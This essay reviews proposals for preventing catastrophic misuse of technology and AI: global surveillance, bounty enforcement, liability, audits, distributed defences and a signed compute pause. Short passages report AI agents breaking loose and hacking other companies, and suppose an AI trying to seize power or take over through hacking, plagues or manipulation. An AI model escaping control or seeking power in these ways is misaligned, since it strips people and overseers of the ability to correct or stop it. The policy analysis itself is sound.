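The example with a million actors also leaves out false alarms. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With about one attempt a year, even that ratio allows only 100 wrongful imprisonments a year, or one per 10,000 capable people. A system that wrongly picked out 1% of them each year would imprison 10,000 innocent people for each plotter.

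### The risk of permanent tyranny

A system that can stop almost every would-be mass murderer can probably also stop almost every dissident. Bostrom accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that merely building it would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance among the technologies that could lock in a regime's values, but adds that surveillance could also expose bioterrorists and coup plotters.

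One reply is to build the surveillance system but leave most of it switched off until an emergency. Another is to limit what its operators can do. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which the system works only if several independent parties permit it, and each official sees only the information they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories, so that nobody could later search them for information about innocent people.

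Nielsen would go further and look for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of liberty. Nielsen finds hope in the fact that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done far less harm than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, despite holding extraordinary amounts of information about people.

These safeguards would help much more against a rogue officer or a prying official than against a government that controlled the whole system, since that government could replace the independent parties and stop wiping the memories. Nielsen's comparison has a similar weakness. Those organisations answer to American courts and elected politicians, so their record isn't evidence of what a dictator would do with the same data.

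Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose the system added a 0.1% chance of permanent tyranny each year. That looks small compared with a 63% chance of devastation. But with only twenty actors and a 0.002% chance of devastation, the system would be fifty times as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Permanent tyranny might also be the worse disaster, because people could eventually recover from losing 15% of the population but, by definition, could not recover from a permanent tyranny.

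### Worldwide surveillance by consent

The tyranny would be less likely if the system were democratic, but the system would also have to be worldwide, and it is hard to see how it could be both. Bostrom writes that if one misuse of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be "unacceptable" for even a single state to refuse to monitor its citizens, including a state whose constitution protects privacy. The calculation supports this, because even flawless policing everywhere else would miss the 1% target if the countries that refused had more than 1% of the capable people.

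Nearly 200 governments would have to agree on the system and on which acts it should stop. Many of them do not hold free elections, so the plan would give powerful new tools to authoritarian rulers. Bostrom's account of the Cold War gives little reason to expect governments to agree. All sides knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom suggests that a few disasters might change people's minds, but if the first pathogen kills billions, there may be no small disaster to learn from. A sufficiently dominant superpower could also, in principle, impose the system without consent in an emergency. Bostrom notes that this would satisfy the argument, which requires the system to work but not to be fully legitimate. Dropping the need for consent makes worldwide surveillance more feasible, but it gives up on democracy and so adds to the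 risk of tyranny.

### Dealing with the weapons and the attackers directly

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković (2024) proposes two alternatives that should come before universal surveillance. The first is to map possible technologies in advance, like the technology trees in strategy games, and avoid the dangerous branches. Ćirković admits that critics may think this too complex, but replies that experts have often called things impossible that later became routine.

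A good map might also be dangerous, since it would show potential attackers where to look. Nielsen suspects that merely naming a destructive technology can do much to bring it about, and thinks this has happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired some of the founders of today's leading companies. The most useful parts of the map would therefore have to stay secret, and Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs gives reasons to doubt that they would.

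The second alternative is to have fewer people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković believes that totalitarianism radicalises many of them, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If surveillance led to totalitarianism, it could create the people it was supposed to catch. That seems possible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and the effect would have to be enormous to cancel out very good policing. A system that stopped 99% of attempts would lose its benefit only if it made attempts a hundred times as common, while one that stopped half of them would lose its benefit if the number doubled.

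Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would achieve much, and guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and with the deadliest weapons a single remaining attacker could cause a catastrophe. Halving the residual does more in the example with a million actors, where it cuts the yearly chance from 63% to 39%, but that is still far above 1%. Ćirković claims only that deradicalisation would buy time. It seems worth trying for that purpose, because it is much harder to abuse than a freedom tag.

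### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is letting ever smaller groups do more damage. Many people in the technology industry say that it is, citing guns, germs, hacking and other tools, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whom he quotes, had looked for a strong trend in the damage that small actors do and found none. Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone 2,000 years earlier. Kelly's claim seems too strong, since the co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 killed 149 other people, although an arsonist in an ancient city might have matched that.

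Damage from past technologies is a poor guide to the risk of a black ball, however, because one new invention could break the trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", said the atomic bomb would never go off, a prediction that a chart of bomb damage up to 1944 would have supported.

But if past data can't count against the hypothesis, it is hard to judge how likely the hypothesis is. Nielsen concedes that nobody can test it in the usual way. One person might reasonably put its probability at 50% and another at 1%. By Bostrom's rule of proportion, the first person would have fifty times as strong a reason to accept surveillance. Hanson adds that anyone who treats unlikely disasters as a reason for stronger government should look just as hard for unlikely disasters that stronger government might cause.

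The question is easier to study for AI than for inventions nobody has thought of yet. Researchers can estimate how many people could build or run a dangerous model by counting chips and measuring how fast algorithms improve.

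## The case for enforcement by private parties

A government that bans dangerous AI can offer a reward to anyone who proves a violation, and leave the searching to employees, competitors and professional investigators. Supporters hope this would catch more offenders than a regulator could, without officials having to watch everyone.

### Paying enforcers with the fine

The modern theory of private enforcement began partly as a way to prevent bribery. If a salaried inspector finds a violation that carries a $10,000 fine, both the inspector and the offender gain if the offender pays the inspector $5,000 to keep quiet. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed letting private enforcers prosecute offenders and keep the fines. An enforcer who could collect $10,000 in court would have no reason to accept less. Enforcers who lost a case would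 have to pay the defendant's legal costs, which would discourage reckless accusations.

*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) points out that this was less radical than it sounded. For centuries England had no public prosecutors, and private individuals took offenders to court for a bounty or a share of the fine. England gradually gave up this system in the nineteenth century.

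Landes and Posner also found a flaw in private enforcement. Because policing is expensive, a government may prefer to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the police catch one offender in ten, a $10,000 fine makes offenders pay for the harm on average. A public agency can keep its spending at the level that catches one in ten. Private enforcers, however, collect $10,000 for each conviction, so competition pushes their spending per conviction up towards that amount. A higher fine makes this worse because it attracts more enforcers.

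That is a good argument against bounties for minor offences, but it matters much less for AI that could kill millions, where a society wants almost no violations and so has reason to pay for a great many enforcers.

### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson turned the idea into a whole system of criminal law in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018). Hanson calls the system fine-insured bounties. It gives four parties a role:

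- Everyone is a potential offender, and must hold insurance that covers at least a few million dollars in fines.
- The insurer pays if a court convicts its client. It can charge risky clients more, or require them to accept monitoring.
- The bounty hunter gathers evidence, argues the case and collects a bounty for a conviction. Hunters are liable for any harm they do along the way.
- The court decides who is guilty.

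Hanson wants many hunters to compete, partly so that they catch one another. Police officers often protect their colleagues, but a hunter could earn a bounty by exposing a corrupt rival.

Andrew Quinn proposed bounties for AI in a 2022 blog post. The website Extinction Bounties, which lists the post as a source in its *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, has since developed a version for catastrophic technologies only. *The Goal*, also on the site, suggests that people could keep using existing AI models, but anyone who trained a more powerful one would probably face a massive fine. The first person to expose them would collect the bounty.

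### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a violation would earn the offender G, the fine is F, and the chance of conviction is p. An offender who cares only about average profit will obey the law if pF > G. If the gain is $100 million and the chance of conviction is 10%, the fine has to exceed $1 billion.

Rewards help by raising p. Suppose 50 people inside a lab know about the violation, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which leaves about a 92% chance that somebody reports it. If a report always led to a conviction, a fine of just over $108 million would be enough.

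| Insiders who know | Chance that at least one reports | Fine needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $2 billion |
| 5 | 23% | $442 million |
| 20 | 64% | $156 million |
| 50 | 92% | $108 million |

The scheme therefore works best against large organisations, which are also the easiest for a government to notice. It gets weaker as projects shrink, and would weaken further if AI agents replaced human researchers who might have reported the project. The 92% figure is also optimistic, because people who join a secret project probably share a belief in it and so would not decide independently whether to report it. If only half of the reported labs were convicted, the fine for a lab with 50 insiders would have to double to about $217 million.

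The gain may also be far larger than $100 million. Deterring a company that expected to earn $100 billion from a forbidden model would take a fine of $108 billion, even with 50 potential informers. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* proposes fining individuals instead, for example $1 million per person, which hunters could claim again for each day that the lab kept working. For a staff of 50, that comes to about $18 billion a year.

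This is probably the scheme's most persuasive feature. Talented engineers have plenty of other job options, and few would accept a job that was likely to bankrupt them within weeks. The threat of bankruptcy would do less to deter a founder who expected to control the most powerful technology in history, because they might never have to pay if they succeeded.

### Hush money

A lab can also pay informers to keep quiet. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* describes a lab that faces a $50 million fine for secretly training a dangerous model. A bounty hunter who reported the lab would receive $10 million of the fine. If the lab instead pays the hunter $15 million to keep quiet, it saves $35 million and the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty. Any bribe between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off.

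Becker and Stigler would solve this by giving the hunter the full $50 million, but then the lab could get a friend to report it and give it the money. Landes and Posner saw this problem, and it would be serious for AI, because a lab could finish its model, turn itself in and lose almost nothing. *Extinction Bounties* considers self-reporting useful because it encourages conspirators to betray one another. Hanson's rule in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019) seems safer, because offenders who quickly turn themselves in pay a lower fine but nobody gets a bounty. A court would also have to take the model away.

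Competition among bounty hunters may help prevent bribery. In the mathematical model in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010), competition stops bribery when many enforcers know about the offence, because an offender who pays one of them can still expect another to prosecute. When only one enforcer knows, bribery is common and the offender pays a bribe equal to the bounty. In this example, that would cut the real penalty from $50 million to $10 million.

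English history fits the model fairly well. Informers usually received half the fine. The law forbade them to settle in private, but the authorities could rarely stop them. But notorious offenders often refused to settle, because another informer might prosecute them anyway. In the early thirteenth century, offenders and victims settled about 40% of one type of private prosecution. Judges then began to send the abandoned cases to a jury. Settlements became less common, but these prosecutions also fell by more than half, because victims received no reward for a conviction.

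A lab with 50 informed employees would have to offer each of them at least $10 million, or $500 million in total, to escape a $50 million fine. If a single outsider held all the evidence, the lab would have to pay only that person. But a lab may not need to offer anything that looks like a bribe. Employees who own shares in the company lose money if the authorities shut the project down, which can keep them silent without anyone breaking the law.

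Hanson would ban private deals, and most contact between hunters and insurers, when the fine is more than about three times the bounty. In the website's example, the fine is five times the bounty. The ban would stop hunters from selling an insurer a warning about a client's plans, so a hunter who learned of a planned violation might wait for it to happen, which for AI could mean waiting until the model was finished. A law could reduce this risk by also offering a bounty for proof of preparations.

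### False accusations and unpaid fines

Bounty hunters earn nothing unless they win, and under Becker and Stigler's rule a failed case would cost them money. Landes and Posner thought framing innocent people would usually be unprofitable, because proving a true charge normally costs less than proving a false one.

Private enforcement works only if the offence is clear. Extinction Bounties proposes leaving the definition of forbidden AI work "a little fuzzy", but warns that poorly defined violations could frighten researchers away from useful work, including safety research. That warning seems right. A compute threshold would be easier to evade, but people would know when they had crossed it. Hanson suggests that a system of competing bounty hunters might work without juries and with a lower standard of proof. Combining these changes with a vague offence and enormous fines would be very dangerous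 for innocent people.

Insurance is supposed to deal with offenders who cannot pay their fines. Extinction Bounties gives the example of an insurer that charges $5 a year to cover 90% of a $1,000 littering fine. The insurer breaks even if about one customer in 180 makes a claim each year. A researcher who wanted $50 million of cover would have to pay about $500,000 a year if the insurer estimated a 1% annual chance of conviction, and that price alone would keep many people out of risky work.

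But the most dangerous people may not buy insurance. Hanson would make it compulsory and punish those who refused with something other than a fine. Extinction Bounties says that requiring it of the whole population would be excessive. In *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, the site proposes jail for offenders who run out of money. Jail might well deter them, but it would not pay the hunter. Unless the government funded the bounty, hunters would earn more by pursuing rich companies than a penniless group with a stolen model.

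### Harm that nobody can repair

Extinction Bounties calculates how large a fine would have to be to match the harm. It values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million. At that value, the expected cost of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is $82 billion, and the expected cost of a 1% chance is $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. No insurer could cover that amount, and no one would be alive to collect it after an extinction.

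*Foom Liability* suggests penalties for near misses instead, such as when an AI tries to gain power but its operators shut it down before it clearly harms anyone. Its guess for the right penalty is about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* discusses making developers pay for the risk in advance. A reader objected that payments set by a central authority would not reveal what the risk was worth, which is what an insurance market is supposed to do.

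Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* is more optimistic about insurers. It gives them much of the credit for safe air travel, because underwriters refused to cover airlines with poor maintenance or training. But airlines had enough crashes for insurers to learn what caused them. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so insurers would have to base their prices on the same disputed forecasts as everyone else.

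### What the state would still have to do

Hanson would privatise detection, prosecution and punishment, but the rest of the system would depend on the state. A legislature would have to define the offence and set the fine and the bounty. Courts would have to decide who was guilty, and somebody with the power to seize property or imprison people would have to enforce their decisions.

Private enforcement is a poor defence against governments themselves. A government that wanted dangerous AI could exempt its own projects, and a bounty hunter could not make a foreign army pay a fine. Labs might also move abroad. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes a treaty, a coalition of willing countries, or American fines for foreigners who do business with Americans. The United States already applies some of its anti-corruption laws and export controls to foreigners in this way, though a foreign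 government could still shield a lab.

The scheme would not eliminate surveillance either. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* contrasts private profit motives with "centralized surveillance", but an insurer that might have to pay a client's AI fines would want to know how many chips the client had bought and what was running on them. Setting premiums by chip purchases is a form of private surveillance. The website itself predicts that insurers would demand activity logs and live data from their clients' systems. In *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that people could lower their premiums by wearing ankle bracelets or letting the insurer read their emails.

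People could refuse monitoring. But as honest clients accepted it in return for lower premiums, those who still refused would increasingly be people with something to hide, and insurers would charge them more. Someone who simply valued privacy might pay the same as a suspected criminal. Hanson leaves open whether hunters should have extra powers to invade people's privacy.

Monitoring by insurers would still be better than Bostrom's freedom tag in one respect, because no single organisation would see everything. But the American constitution's limits on searches mostly bind the government and not private companies, and officials could demand or buy the insurers' records. The extent of the surveillance would depend on who needs cover. Extinction Bounties expects its scheme to affect a few thousand leading researchers, in which case most people would hardly notice it. If everyone with a powerful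 graphics card needed a policy, insurers would be monitoring a large part of the population.

### What existing rewards have achieved

Fine-insured bounties are untested, but the United States already pays people to expose some offences. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* puts the total since 2011 at almost $2 billion, shared among nearly 400 people, an average of about $5 million each. The largest award was $279 million in 2023, reportedly for information about bribery at the telecoms company Ericsson.

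The figures include only conspiracies that leaked, and nobody knows how many stayed secret, so they don't prove the website's claim that even the best-hidden conspiracies reliably leak. The SEC also said that the tip behind the record award had widened an existing investigation.

The False Claims Act goes further by letting private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the proceeds. The Justice Department counted 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year and said whistleblowers' cases had brought in more than $2.4 billion. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, spent seven years documenting payments to doctors and received about $266 million from a $900 million settlement in 2022. He had filed the suit ten years earlier, a long wait even for a fraud case and far too slow a process for stopping a training run.

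A Texas abortion law, SB 8, is a more contested example. From September 2021, it let almost any private person sue anyone who performed or assisted an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, for at least $10,000 plus legal costs. State officials could not enforce the law, which made it very hard for clinics to challenge it in court before somebody sued them. In the first month, Texas clinics performed about half as many abortions as a year earlier, although hardly anyone had sued.

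This shows that the threat of private lawsuits can change behaviour very quickly. However, it worked on clinics that operated openly and wanted to obey the law, and many patients travelled to other states. A secret AI lab might be much harder to deter. SB 8 also did not let defendants who won recover their legal costs, a protection that Becker and Stigler had proposed.

Rewards for informants may work better against chip smuggling, because smuggling leaves invoices and shipping records and usually involves several people. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants a share of the fines for breaking export controls on AI chips. The government would still investigate the tips and impose the fines.

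### Making someone pay for the damage

Victims can also enforce rules by suing. They usually have to show that the defendant was careless, which is difficult when few outsiders understand how a model works. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay damages even if it had taken reasonable care. The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Courts would not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and developers, who know their systems best, would have a reason to look for better ones.

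A lawsuit still needs a surviving victim and a defendant with enough money to pay. In a 2024 paper, Weil therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, would have frontier companies share liability for damage that one of them could not pay for alone. This would give each company a financial reason to care about how safely its competitors operate.

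The developer is not the only possible defendant. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers four in *d/acc* (2025):

| Who would pay | What this would encourage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Keeping control of what the AI does | Some are poor or anonymous |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Limiting dangerous uses | An open-weight model may have no deployer to sue |
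| Developers | Building safer models | They cannot control every later use |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hacks | Better security | Some could not have stopped the attack |

Buterin thinks that making users liable gives the best incentives. It would favour AI tools that respond closely to a person's wishes over systems that act on their own, and it would give companies less reason to monitor their customers or check their identities. Some users could not pay damages, but Buterin replies that the average customer can, so developers would still want to sell products that kept their customers out of court. That is true of ordinary accidents, but a single anonymous user might cause a catastrophe. Buterin accepts that somebody with more money should be liable too.

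Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and that liability would not reach them. If liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Building that ability would require much more cooperation from governments than changing liability law would.

### Licensed private auditors

Auditors can look for problems before anyone is harmed. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for this work in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check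 the results and withdraw licences when standards slipped.

Accounting firms already work in a similar way. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses Arthur Andersen to show how much an auditor has to lose. The firm collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, though that risk had not stopped it from approving them.

Illinois has gone furthest in applying this model to AI. Its law SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that the audits will begin in 2028. California passed two laws in 2026 to develop standards for AI auditors and ban unregistered ones, and Virginia ordered a study of how to license them.

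Auditors will also need reliable tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed its own safety plan, but compliance does not show that the plan was good enough.

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards in place of differing state laws, so the bill could displace stricter state rules. OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require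 independent audits of AI models*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent auditors and records made at the time. Without them, someone who arrives months after a training run may have to rely on the company's own account. Auditors also see only the companies that let them in, so a government would still need an informer or its own investigators to find a hidden lab.

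## The case for spreading defences instead of restricting AI

Inspectors and bounty hunters can both miss a hidden lab. Supporters of distributed defence want to limit the harm such a lab could do, so that less depends on finding it.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin (2023) gave the best-known version of this approach in *My techno-optimism* and called it d/acc. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. Differential acceleration means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin would favour technologies that help people protect themselves rather than help attackers, and that spread power rather than concentrate it. He doesn't expect profit-seeking companies to choose these technologies on their own.

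Buterin holds this view because of two fears. In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He also worries that a body powerful enough to prevent such an outcome would become a world government that nobody could escape. Many of his readers seem to share the second fear. He once asked people on three platforms whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay for everyone if a technology were too dangerous for general use. They overwhelmingly chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named.

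Buterin argues in *d/acc* that free societies do best where defence is easier than attack, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of fighting, followed by rule by the strongest. His examples of the right kind of defence are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia where many people long lived outside any state. He contrasts them with medieval castles, which protected the lords.

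Two examples don't prove much. Afghanistan's mountains have also helped people resist invaders, but they have sheltered warlords as well as villagers. Easy defence may keep out foreign conquerors without making a country's own rulers less oppressive. The other half of the argument seems stronger, because frightened people often accept a protector with few limits on its power. Bostrom's freedom tag would be much easier to introduce after an attack than before one.

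Buterin explains why he wants all the elements together by dropping them one at a time:

- Without defence, everyone gets powerful tools, whatever the tools are good for. This may prevent one group's dictatorship, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes charge and never leaves. It also does nothing to stop AI systems from taking power from humans as a whole.
- Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority, which may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin points out that research funded by governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.
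- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

The origin of Covid is still in dispute, so the WHO's slowness is the better example. Buterin also weakens the point about cheating by admitting that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far and saying only that such restraint cannot last forever. The main nuclear treaty has been in force since 1970, and a halt to AI that lasted as long would satisfy most people who want one.

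### Resilience or nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support a similar policy for different reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and doubt it will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They say their opponents favour nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

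Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer cannot build a model that nobody can misuse, because the harm usually depends on facts the model lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, could write the same text for a shop as for a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud without restricting the model. They would put most defences at the point where an attacker has to act on the world.

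Narayanan and Kapoor call the general goal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand a shock and keep working. They sort the measures into four groups. The first three should help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and preparing specific defences such as early-warning systems. The fourth includes open-weight models and competition among regulators. They concede that the measures in this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, and would pursue them cautiously while preparing to change course.

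So their case against nonproliferation depends partly on a forecast, and events in 2026 have counted against part of it. They argued that a badly behaved AI system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say that AI agents began to break loose at OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents had not yet been released, so customers' caution could not have prevented the damage.

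This is less of a problem for the objection that nonproliferation is brittle. If a government relies on keeping a model secret, one theft of the weights can undo years of work, and there may be no other defences in place. Limiting the number of models also makes more products depend on the same one and share its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

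In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions that gain only a few months are useful mainly if somebody uses that time to prepare.

### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, works out what that preparation would involve in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes two things a government might want to control. One is the frontier, the best AI at any given time, which takes ever more computing power to train. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The first developer to reach that level may need a huge data centre, but the cost of reaching it then falls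 quickly for everyone else.

Toner illustrates the second problem by imagining that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by monitoring a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

She would treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Suppose experts foresee an ability *f* months before the first model has it, and attackers get it *l* months after that. A defence that takes *d* months to build will be ready in time if *d* is no greater than *f + l*. If hospitals need two years to replace their vulnerable software and attackers get the ability six months after the first model does, the hospitals need at least eighteen months' warning before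 that model exists.

Toner wants earlier warning of new AI abilities, through better tests and forecasts, and more time before those abilities spread. Developers could provide that time by holding back open release for months or even a year or two. She therefore supports some nonproliferation, to give more time to people who are actually building a defence.

Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack as well as a nation state, and that in April it announced Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended, and few have security staff who could act on a warning.

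Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have neglected this work. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies. They admit that the US government isn't good at this. That is a serious problem for their plan, because a defence that depends on thousands of organisations can fail at any of them.

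### Software: better locks, old doors

Software offers the best evidence that defenders can gain from the same tools as attackers. Fuzzers, which anyone can download, feed a program vast numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it crash. They have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan say fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do. The transition was rough, though, and for a while teenagers could bring down leading websites.

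Attackers have a lasting advantage because they need to find only one flaw. If a program has 50 serious flaws and its owners have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of finding them all. To have a 95% chance of finding all 50, they would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

Instead of hunting for flaws one by one, programmers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that code has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A computer then checks the proof. The difficulty has been the amount of work involved. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a paper by the formal methods company Galois, argues that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of this work. Galois has a commercial interest in the idea, but it can point to AI systems that have helped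 solve long-standing mathematical problems and have translated prize-winning proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If proofs were easy to produce, they would improve security a lot, because one verified library (code that other programs reuse) can protect every program that uses it. But each proof covers only the properties its writers specified. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error would not stop a thief with a stolen password. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and using other measures for larger programs and faster results.

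Galois is more hopeful and suggests that security may no longer depend on patching each flaw before attackers exploit it. That seems plausible for new software. But somebody still has to install the better version on a hospital scanner running ten-year-old code, and until then an attacker with a good AI model probably has the advantage.

### Biology: filters, tests and vaccines

Buterin describes how biological defence might work in 2042. Scientists find a new virus early by testing wastewater. Within about a day, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people do nothing unusual, because filters already clean the air around them. The outbreak ends after 60% of people follow simple rules, such as wearing a mask when the tester beeps.

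The effects of defences like these multiply. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Suppose a virus starts with an R of 3 and filtration halves its spread, bringing R down to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that make each of them 80% less likely to pass it on, transmission falls by another 48%, and R drops to 0.78. None of this requires police to find the person who released the virus, and the same filters would work against a natural outbreak.

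The same measures would fail against a disease as contagious as measles. They would cut R from 15 to 3.9, so the disease would keep spreading until a vaccine arrived. Attackers probably have their most dangerous advantage in biology, where a virus copies itself without further effort from them, while defenders have to manufacture and deliver every filter and dose.

For that reason nearly everyone in this camp would also make the attack harder to prepare. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan would track dangerous materials, because they argue that AI may supply information but a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* gives another reason to put checks at this stage, because nobody can see what a user asks a capable model once it runs on local hardware.

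These checks are themselves a kind of nonproliferation. They affect far fewer people than monitoring every user of AI would, but somebody still has to examine the customers. Even Buterin's air testers would produce a map of where sick people have been. He proposes cryptographic methods that would let people contribute readings with less risk of exposing their own data.

### When there isn't enough time

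The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that putting these defences in place would take too long. Fifty years might be enough to filter the world's air and rebuild its software, but critics in the AI safety community think AI may match humans within about three years and far surpass them three years after that. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

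Toner does not claim that adaptation would be fast enough. She would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines smarter than itself.

Buterin thinks the same defences would help against an AI that tried to take over. It would probably have to hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people, so better security, medicine and public debate would each block a route. These defences would make a takeover harder, but a superintelligence might find another route.

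### The three-signature pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years to gain time. This is a large concession from an advocate of decentralisation, because it requires central control over computing power.

Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received fresh signatures each week from all three of a group of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while they shut down another's. Anyone could confirm this if the bodies published the signatures on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. Inspectors would check data centres at random. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

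Requiring all three bodies to sign gives each one a veto. The table compares this rule with looser ones, on the assumption that each body independently has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week because of an accident or technical fault.

| Signatures needed | Bodies that must refuse in order to stop the chips | Bodies someone must control to keep them running | Chance of an accidental stop in a year |
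|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 14% |
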